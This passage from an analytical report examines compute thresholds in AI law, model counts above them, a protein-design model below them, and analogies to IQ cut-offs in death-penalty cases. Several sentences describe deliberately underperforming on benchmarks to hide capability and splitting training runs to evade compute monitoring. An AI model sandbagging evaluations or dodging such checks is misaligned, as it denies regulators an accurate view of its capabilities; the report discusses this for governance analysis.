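A law can settle all these questions in writing, much as accounting rules settle what counts as revenue. Technical standards could also help, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). With fixed rules, anyone with the company's records can reproduce the count, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give chemistry relative to programming.

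### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, as an indication | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notification, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
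| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Notifying the government and sharing safety test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Applies from January 2026 | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Applies from January 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports for large developers |

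The lower EU threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the basic duties for all general-purpose models, and the duties for models with systemic risk are much more expensive to meet. Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

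A provider can contest the 10^25 presumption when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the designation.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used compute to determine which companies had to tell the government about their plans. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations. Heim noted in April 2024 that no publicly known model had reached that level, so the threshold was meant for future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than a month before xAI released the first model known to exceed the threshold.

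State legislatures then adopted the same number. California's SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so compute alone doesn't determine a company's duties. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

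Also in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order contains no compute threshold, and an executive order can't by itself repeal a state law.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI searched company announcements, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It identified 33, plus 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports "over 30" such models as of June 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first, and companies announced about two more each month during 2024.

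Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI considers the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may not have crossed the American threshold.

Many of the other estimates are uncertain too, because most leading developers no longer publish the figures. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and came from companies with enough chips. It estimated the compute of several others from their benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models for which both are known. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate based on its scores was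 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU threshold.

Twelve of the 25 numerical estimates lie between 1.0 and 2.2 times the threshold, so an error of average size could move any of them below it. One of these, for Inflection-2.5, depends on a judgement call. The model's developers said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model that used that much.

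Outside counts of this kind therefore partly measure capability. A regulator with access to company records can do much better, but journalists, competitors and the public usually can't check whether a company was right to leave its model off the list.

The number of models above the thresholds should also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 if trends continued, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 is over 200. These figures count models that share a training run once, so DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3, count as one. A law that counted every released version separately would cover more models.

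The projection's accuracy is hard to assess because public data on training compute has fallen behind. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies may have trained much larger models since then without disclosing how much compute they used.

### The debate on raising the EU line

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which doesn't need a new vote on the whole law. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep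 the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 10^25 compute threshold. It also confirmed that the Commission may change the figure by delegated act. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Either body can also block an individual change within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

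As of December 2026, no delegated act appears to have changed the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. Keeping the same threshold gives companies a predictable rule, but the rule covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier.

How far to raise the threshold depends on how many models the law should cover. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they recommend 10^26 FLOP and regular reviews. But on Epoch AI's 2025 list, 10^26 would have covered only two models with known compute estimates. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered 12, plus some of the eight without estimates, which is closer to the suggested 10 to 20.

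The lower of these figures would have given France most of what it wanted. The only two models on the list from an EU company were by the French firm Mistral, and were estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. The Commission could have raised the threshold to 3 × 10^25 to exempt both, and still covered GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

Any fixed compute threshold would need regular updates. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would offset only about 17 months of growth.

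### Why regulators chose compute

Heim argues that compute should trigger further scrutiny and shouldn't determine by itself which rules apply to a model. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter that takes little effort to apply and works early. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, the law can require strong security before there is a model to steal. Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pretraining.

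The cost of a training run also rises roughly in proportion to its compute, so a compute threshold keeps most small companies and universities out of scope. At the optimistic price of $1.80 an hour per chip that Heim uses, the hypothetical month on 10,000 chips would cost about $13 million, before salaries and failed attempts. But chips become cheaper over time, so smaller organisations can gradually afford runs that cross a fixed threshold.

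Another advantage is that the compute count is hard to manipulate without weakening the model. Deliberate failure on a benchmark can hide a model's capability, whereas training with half the compute and the same methods reduces it. However, developers who switch to more efficient methods can cut compute without losing capability.

Finally, outsiders can in principle check the compute count without seeing the model. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so they could confirm a developer's figures or report a large undisclosed run. Ansari rates this monitoring as feasible today, but points out that each provider sees only its own customers. A company could split a training run among several providers or use its own data centre.

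For now, the EU rules rely on figures that companies report themselves, as the American order did. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's internal software could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

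### How well compute tracks capability and harm

For a compute threshold to track the harm a law is concerned with, more compute has to mean more capability, and more capability has to mean more danger.

Training compute is related to benchmark scores, since Epoch AI could estimate compute from scores to within a factor of about two. Scaling laws also link larger training runs to lower loss, but they hold for a given method, and methods improve. In Epoch AI's test, DeepSeek-v2 scored as well as a typical model with 4.6 times its training compute.

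A larger model may also not be much more capable. Grok 4, the largest known model, trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. Better methods may also partly explain the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses that METR found in 2026, though the published data can't separate their effect from that of larger training runs.

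Efficiency gains and growing training runs call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. Suppose that each year the compute needed for a given capability halves and the largest training runs grow fivefold. After two years, a regulator who considers that capability dangerous would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 operations to 2.5 × 10^24. A regulator who only wants to cover frontier models would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^26, a hundred times the lower figure.

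The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which supports raising the compute threshold as those models improve. Erben and colleagues also recommend a threshold that moves with the frontier, because it is hard to track how much compute a fixed level of capability requires. But older models remain as risky as before, so raising the threshold is only reasonable if defences have improved or other rules cover the older models' capabilities. Heim accepts this reliance on other rules and would leave many of AI's effects on society to rules about how people use it.

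Compute used after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so the same trained model can do better with more time. None of that computation counts towards the threshold. Epoch AI stopped using benchmark scores to estimate the compute of such models because the earlier relationship between the two may not hold for them. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best measure available before deployment, but say that its correlation with capability has weakened for this and related reasons.

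Distillation creates a similar gap. The student in the earlier example could inherit much of its teacher's skill with a count of 2.8 × 10^24 operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this case by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. But applying this rule requires finding out where a model's training text came from, which is harder than counting operations.

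The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds in general in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Her criticism is strongest against a fixed number that legislators treat as a boundary between safe and dangerous models. It is weaker against Heim's version, in which exceeding the threshold leads to an examination that can clear a harmless model. Even under that version, a dangerous model below the threshold may never be examined.

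### ESM3, a specialised model below the line

ESM3, which designs proteins, is such a model if its critics are right about its risks. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to develop medicines, but it might also help someone design a dangerous biological agent.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. An attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and considerable skill.

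Training ESM3, a model that generates proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the EU threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 wouldn't put ESM3 in the systemic-risk class, because only general-purpose models can belong to it. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion for general-purpose models, and ESM3 doesn't meet it. The guidelines also list models built for chess or for simulating physical systems as examples of what the rules don't cover.

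The text of the Act is less clear. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as significantly general, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models individually, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The Commission could designate a model below the compute threshold, but it would first have to accept that skill at many tasks within biology makes a model general-purpose. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of that term. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

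The revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESM3's reported total is about ten times the biological threshold, but that total is consistent with the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an online service with safety filters. The only version that anybody can download is the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. By the standard formula, training it on 771 billion tokens would have taken only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so it too would have been below the biological threshold unless its developers repeated the training data about 15 times.

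## Can a legal threshold take its authority from a theory of intelligence?

Legislators usually defend a compute threshold as a convenient filter. A defence based on a theory of intelligence would be stronger if it worked, because companies could then dispute how their models were measured but not the threshold itself. Some people hope that a theory can supply the whole rule, while others want only a scale on which legislators can set the threshold. Others think that a threshold gets its authority from the procedure used to set it, or that the law should leave out general intelligence.

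### Deriving the cut-off value from a theory

The most ambitious argument has three premises:

1. A theory ranks all AI systems in one order.
2. The theory identifies a point in that order at which something important changes.
3. That change makes the systems beyond the point dangerous enough to justify extra duties.

A scientific theory can give a legal threshold its authority. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out, but above the critical mass the reaction grows. Physicists can calculate the critical mass for a given material and shape, and nobody needs a further argument for staying below it. Someone still has to decide how large the safety margin should be.

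No theory of intelligence provides a threshold for AI like the critical mass in nuclear physics. The universal intelligence ranking depends on the reference machine, and growth-rate measures can place a harmless program that is too slow to be useful above every language model. The most plausible candidate for a threshold is the level at which AI systems can build better successors without human help, since progress might then speed up sharply. But whether it does also depends on the supply of chips and on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. There is no score on any of the formal measures at which progress is known to speed up in this way.

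### Drawing a conventional line on a real scale

Proponents of a legal threshold could make a more modest argument and concede that the cut-off value is a choice. They would argue that most differences between AI models lie along one dimension, so careful measurements will rank the models in nearly the same order, and that a line on such a scale is not arbitrary merely because legislators could have put it elsewhere. A speed limit of 50 km/h, for example, could have been 45, but a car's speed can still be measured objectively.

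The history of thermometers shows how a partly conventional measure can gain this kind of agreement. Early makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each thermometer and divided the distance between them into equal steps. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at those two points but not in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44. Water was even worse because it contracts as it warms from 0°C to 4°C and then expands, so a water thermometer gives almost the same reading at 0°C and 8°C.

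In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found that air thermometers gave closely matching readings even when he changed the density of the air, while mercury thermometers gave different readings if they were made with different kinds of glass. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the efficiency of an ideal heat engine, which doesn't depend on any particular substance. Gas thermometers closely matched his scale. The size of a degree is still a convention, but instruments built on different principles now give the same reading.

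Measures of AI capability have converged only partly. Different ways of combining the same benchmarks often give similar rankings, but this is weak evidence of convergence because they share the same data. Pretraining loss is a more independent measure, and it ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, ranks GPT-4.5 well behind o3. A defender of benchmarks could reply that loss is a poor measure of capability, and may be right, since loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. But because the two measures disagree, choosing between them depends on an argument about what capability is.

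Researchers have found a strong general factor in AI test scores, though they don't know what causes it. Kearns provides further evidence that such scores measure something real. Kearns left out each of 19 puzzle sets in turn and predicted how the best-scoring models would do on it. In all 19 cases, predictions based on the other 18 sets were more accurate than those based on model size, so capability scores contain information that parameter counts don't. However, the score-based predictions used five dimensions rather than one, and correlations between individual puzzle sets ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. A threshold set by convention on an index of general capability would be less arbitrary than one based on model size, but the capability scale is much less settled than the temperature scale.

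### IQ cut-offs in death-penalty law

American courts already apply a legal threshold on a scale of intelligence when they decide whether some defendants can be executed. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The Court argued that such people are less able to learn from experience, reason logically and control their impulses, which makes them less culpable and less likely to be deterred by the threat of execution. They also face a higher risk of wrongful execution, partly because they may confess to crimes they didn't commit.

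The ruling relied on clinical definitions that require low intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before age 18. Clinicians typically place the IQ cut-off for low intellectual functioning between 70 and 75. The Court largely left it to the states to turn these definitions into rules.

Test makers scale IQ so that the population has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, so about 2.3% of people score below it if scores are normally distributed. This gives the number a precise statistical meaning, but nothing in the scale shows that people become more responsible for their actions between 69 and 71. Someone could use the same scale and draw the line 45 points lower. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wants to overrule Atkins, argues that the common law exempted only people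 with far more severe disabilities, whose IQs were generally around 25.

Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as a final cutoff for intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall, a prisoner sentenced to death for murder, had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, so the state's courts refused to consider other evidence of his disability. The Supreme Court struck down this rule by a 5–4 vote in *Hall v. Florida* (2014).

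Their main reason was measurement error. A person who takes the same kind of test twice may get different scores because of illness, practice or lucky guesses. Psychologists estimate the typical size of such errors as

standard error = 15 × √(1 − reliability)

where reliability is the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of the test. A reliability of 0.97 gives a standard error of about 2.6 points. The true score lies within about two standard errors of the measured one with 95% confidence, so a score of 71 stands for a range from about 66 to 76. Florida had relied on a scientific instrument while ignoring what its designers knew about its precision.

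The majority wrote, "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." A defendant whose score falls within the margin of error must be able to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about daily life. In effect, the inquiry now extends to scores of about 75, which raises the share of the population who could qualify for it from 2.3% to 4.8%. In Moore v. Texas (2017), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74. It added that states don't have to follow everything in the latest medical guide but may not disregard current medical standards.

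### Five scores and no formula

Neither ruling settled what to do when a person has several IQ scores. That question reached the Supreme Court in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). An Alabama jury had convicted Joseph Clifton Smith of murder, and his IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below. A federal trial court called it a close case, considered Smith's difficulties in daily life as well as his scores, and found him intellectually disabled.

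Some possible ways to reduce his five scores to one number are:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest score minus its standard error of 3 | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | about 72 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.6 | about 69 |

A composite score measures how unusual the whole set of results is. Smith's five scores fall short of 100 by a combined 127 points. Scoring far below average on five tests is rarer than doing so on one, so the composite is lower than the average of the five scores. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the composite is 100 − 127/√(5 + 20r). A correlation of 0.6 would give a composite of about 69, though 0.6 is probably too low for good IQ tests. The result therefore depends on a correlation that experts would have to estimate, and none of the experts in the case had calculated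 a composite.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that courts could use a composite, a median or an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster. He considered it indefensible to rely on the bottom of the range around the lowest score. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that all parties agreed the Constitution prescribes no single formula, and that the experts had reached their conclusions by weighing the scores together with other evidence.

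They even disagreed about whether errors were more likely to make scores too low or too high. Alito cited psychologists who trust higher scores more, because anxiety, tiredness and deliberate failure all lower a result. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that a cluster of scores far below average suggests the true score is lower still. Both arguments have merit, since Alito's concerns bad test conditions and Sotomayor's concerns chance.

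On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the case as one it shouldn't have taken, without deciding how courts should combine multiple IQ scores such as Smith's five. The lower courts' ruling stands, so Alabama can't execute Smith. The justices didn't announce a vote, but The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that it was five to four. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the treatment of multiple scores as unresolved.

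### What carries over to AI models

The argument about measurement error applies directly to benchmarks. If a model answers half of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond correctly, the limited number of questions alone gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from 43% to 57%. A law with a cut-off at 52% would need a rule for scores this close to it. Under the reasoning in Hall, a score within the margin of error would lead to a closer examination and wouldn't by itself settle the model's status.

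Legislators also face the difficulty of combining scores, but unlike the courts, they can choose a formula before anyone takes the tests. Neither side can then pick the method that favours it in a particular case.

A prisoner facing execution has an incentive to score low on an IQ test, and a company has a similar incentive to make its model score low when the model is close to a legal threshold. As Alito reads Moore, courts may not infer from such a motive that the true score lies in the upper part of the error range. That rule makes sense when a person's life is at stake, but it would be a poor one for AI, where a regulator should be free to act on evidence that a company weakened its model for the test.

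Repeated testing is easier with AI models than with people. A person remembers earlier tests, while an evaluator can give a fresh copy of a model thousands of new questions. Repetition reduces random error but not errors that affect every run in the same way, such as those caused by a badly designed harness. The Supreme Court majority made the same point about people when it said that similar scores don't prove the result is right if the examiner gives the test in a consistently flawed way.

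The biggest difference is that AI models have no settled reference population. An IQ of 70 has meaning because test makers compare each person with a large sample of people. Even that sample needs updating, because raw results rose by about three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Any score that compares an AI model with other models shifts as companies release new ones.

A law could compare AI models with people instead, which would provide a more stable reference population. But a person's IQ is informative partly because human abilities tend to go together. A language model can outperform most experts in chemistry and still fail at tasks that a child finds easy, so a model and a person with the same total score may have very different abilities.

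### Authority from procedure

Another defence of thresholds holds that a legal line has authority if the people it affects can see how officials drew it, reproduce the result, challenge it and expect revisions on stated grounds. This defence doesn't need a true theory of intelligence, because an AI threshold can meet these conditions even if experts disagree about what intelligence is. Bommasani and colleagues come close to this view. They describe thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to start from the outcome they want. They also recommend a mechanism for changing a threshold's value and for replacing the metric when it stops working.

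Legislation normally sets thresholds this way. Voting ages and tax brackets don't follow from theories of maturity or wealth, and people generally accept them. This approach also gives companies something useful to argue about, since a provider that challenges the EU's compute presumption, for example, doesn't first have to refute a definition of intelligence.

But a good procedure is not enough. A law that regulated every model whose name has more than eight letters could be public, reproducible, open to challenge and regularly revised, and it would still be absurd. Florida's rule was public too, and anyone could check whether a score was above 70, but the justices rejected it because it misused the score and could lead to the execution of people whom the Constitution protects. The procedure must therefore include a reason to think that the measured quantity is related to the law's purpose.

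Procedures that leave more room for judgement also have drawbacks. Alito complains that the approach in Smith's case turns hearings into contests between experts, in which the outcome depends on whom the judge believes. A large AI company could hire more experts than a regulator. A hearing also doesn't guarantee that the decision will follow the evidence about the person. In June 2026, the justices declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that he is likely to face execution even though experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for it.

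For AI, the best version of this position would probably use a simple published formula to select models for review, and require written reasons for each review's outcome. The formula would make the selection predictable, and the review would catch some of the formula's mistakes.

### Measuring danger instead of intelligence

If a threshold needs a link to harm anyway, legislators could measure danger directly. This argument assumes that the law exists to prevent particular harms, that general intelligence is only loosely related to them, and that more direct measures are available.

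Blood-alcohol limits rest on a well-supported link between a measurement and a risk. Richard Blomberg and colleagues compared drivers who had crashed in two American cities with drivers who passed the same places at the same time of day a week later. The risk of a crash was about 1.4 times a sober driver's at a blood-alcohol level of 0.05%, 2.7 times at 0.08% and 4.8 times at 0.10%. The risk rises smoothly, with no jump at any legal limit. Most American states use 0.08% for adult drivers, Utah and many European countries use 0.05%, and Sweden uses 0.02%. Legislators still have to choose a limit, but they can use the research to estimate roughly how much risk each one allows.

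Nobody has a comparable curve for AI capability. Harm from a model depends on who uses it, which safeguards it has and how well potential victims can defend themselves, and all of these change quickly. A reporting system for AI incidents, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend, could supply some of the missing data and would alert regulators to harms they hadn't anticipated. But some companies may not report incidents, just as some vaccine reactions go unreported even where reporting is mandatory. Researchers would also need to know how much people use each model, just as Blomberg and colleagues needed data on drivers who hadn't crashed. For the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, waiting for enough incidents to draw a curve would mean allowing the harms the threshold is meant to prevent.

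In the meantime, regulators can test for dangerous capabilities. A threshold might apply to any model that substantially improves a novice's chance of completing the steps needed to make a biological weapon, or that can break into a well-defended computer network without help. Such a rule could cover a specialised model with a poor general score, and it is easier to explain to the public than a rule based on a principal component. The evaluators still have to choose the tasks, the novices and the size of the improvement that counts, but they can justify these choices by the harm they want to prevent.

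Dangerous-capability tests can miss dangers that nobody has written a test for. A general capability score may be useful as a warning, because a model that is much better at most tasks is more likely to have a dangerous skill the tests didn't cover. Like other evaluations, dangerous-capability tests also come too late to guide security during training.

A law can instead apply to developers, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Accountants already measure spending, and a company can't avoid the law by splitting one large training run into several. The duties can also cover things that no test of a single model reveals, such as weak security or a model the company uses internally but never releases. The law could also take a developer's conduct into account. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking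 any law, which is one reason to consider broader protection for whistleblowers.

Company size is a poor guide to danger when a small company builds a hazardous specialised model, or when someone modifies a model that a large company has released for download. It is a better guide to who can afford expensive duties. Combining company size with dangerous-capability tests would cover more cases than either alone, and neither requires a definition of intelligence.

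### The case for theory

Theory can still improve a threshold without supplying its authority, by exposing hidden choices so that legislators can debate them. The formula for universal intelligence seems to contain no weights that anyone picked, and it took proofs to show how much can depend on the choice of reference machine. The composite formula for Smith's IQ similarly shows, on a smaller scale, that the answer depends on the correlation between the tests.

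Theory can also rule out bad measures. One can reject a scale that scores every language model at zero without knowing the correct definition of intelligence, just as physicists could discard the water thermometer before they understood heat.

Finally, a theory can justify revising a proxy. Five justices relied on the theory of measurement error to conclude that Florida was using the number 70 wrongly, even though the theory hadn't produced that number. In AI, scaling laws help explain why training compute once tracked capability fairly well and why better training methods weaken the link. A regulator who understands the reason for a proxy can notice when that reason no longer holds, instead of having to wait for the threshold to fail in some obvious way.

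### False scientific authority

The same formulas can make a policy choice look like a scientific finding. A minister who announces that "models with a score above 2.1 are dangerous" has decided which tasks to include, how to weight them and how much risk is acceptable. Because the threshold looks scientific, opponents have to find an error in the mathematics, when their real objection may be that the government has accepted too much risk or too little.

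Alito made a version of this complaint in his dissent in the Supreme Court case about Florida. He wrote that earlier rulings had looked to the standards of American society, while the majority now relied on those of professional societies. The majority answered that expert views inform the decision but don't dictate it. That division of labour is sensible but hard to maintain. Smith's case began with a moral question about who deserves the harshest punishment, and much of the argument ended up being about medians and error ranges.

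The danger may be greater for AI. The companies subject to a threshold employ many of the people who understand the measures best, and few legislators could spot a convenient assumption in a capability index. A compute threshold is less vulnerable because everyone can see that a round number like 10^25 is a choice.

Legislators can reduce the problem by writing their decisions into the law separately from the calculation. The text would list the tasks and their weights, state which harm the threshold is meant to prevent, and explain why officials chose it over a higher or lower one. Someone who thinks chemistry should carry more weight could then propose an amendment.
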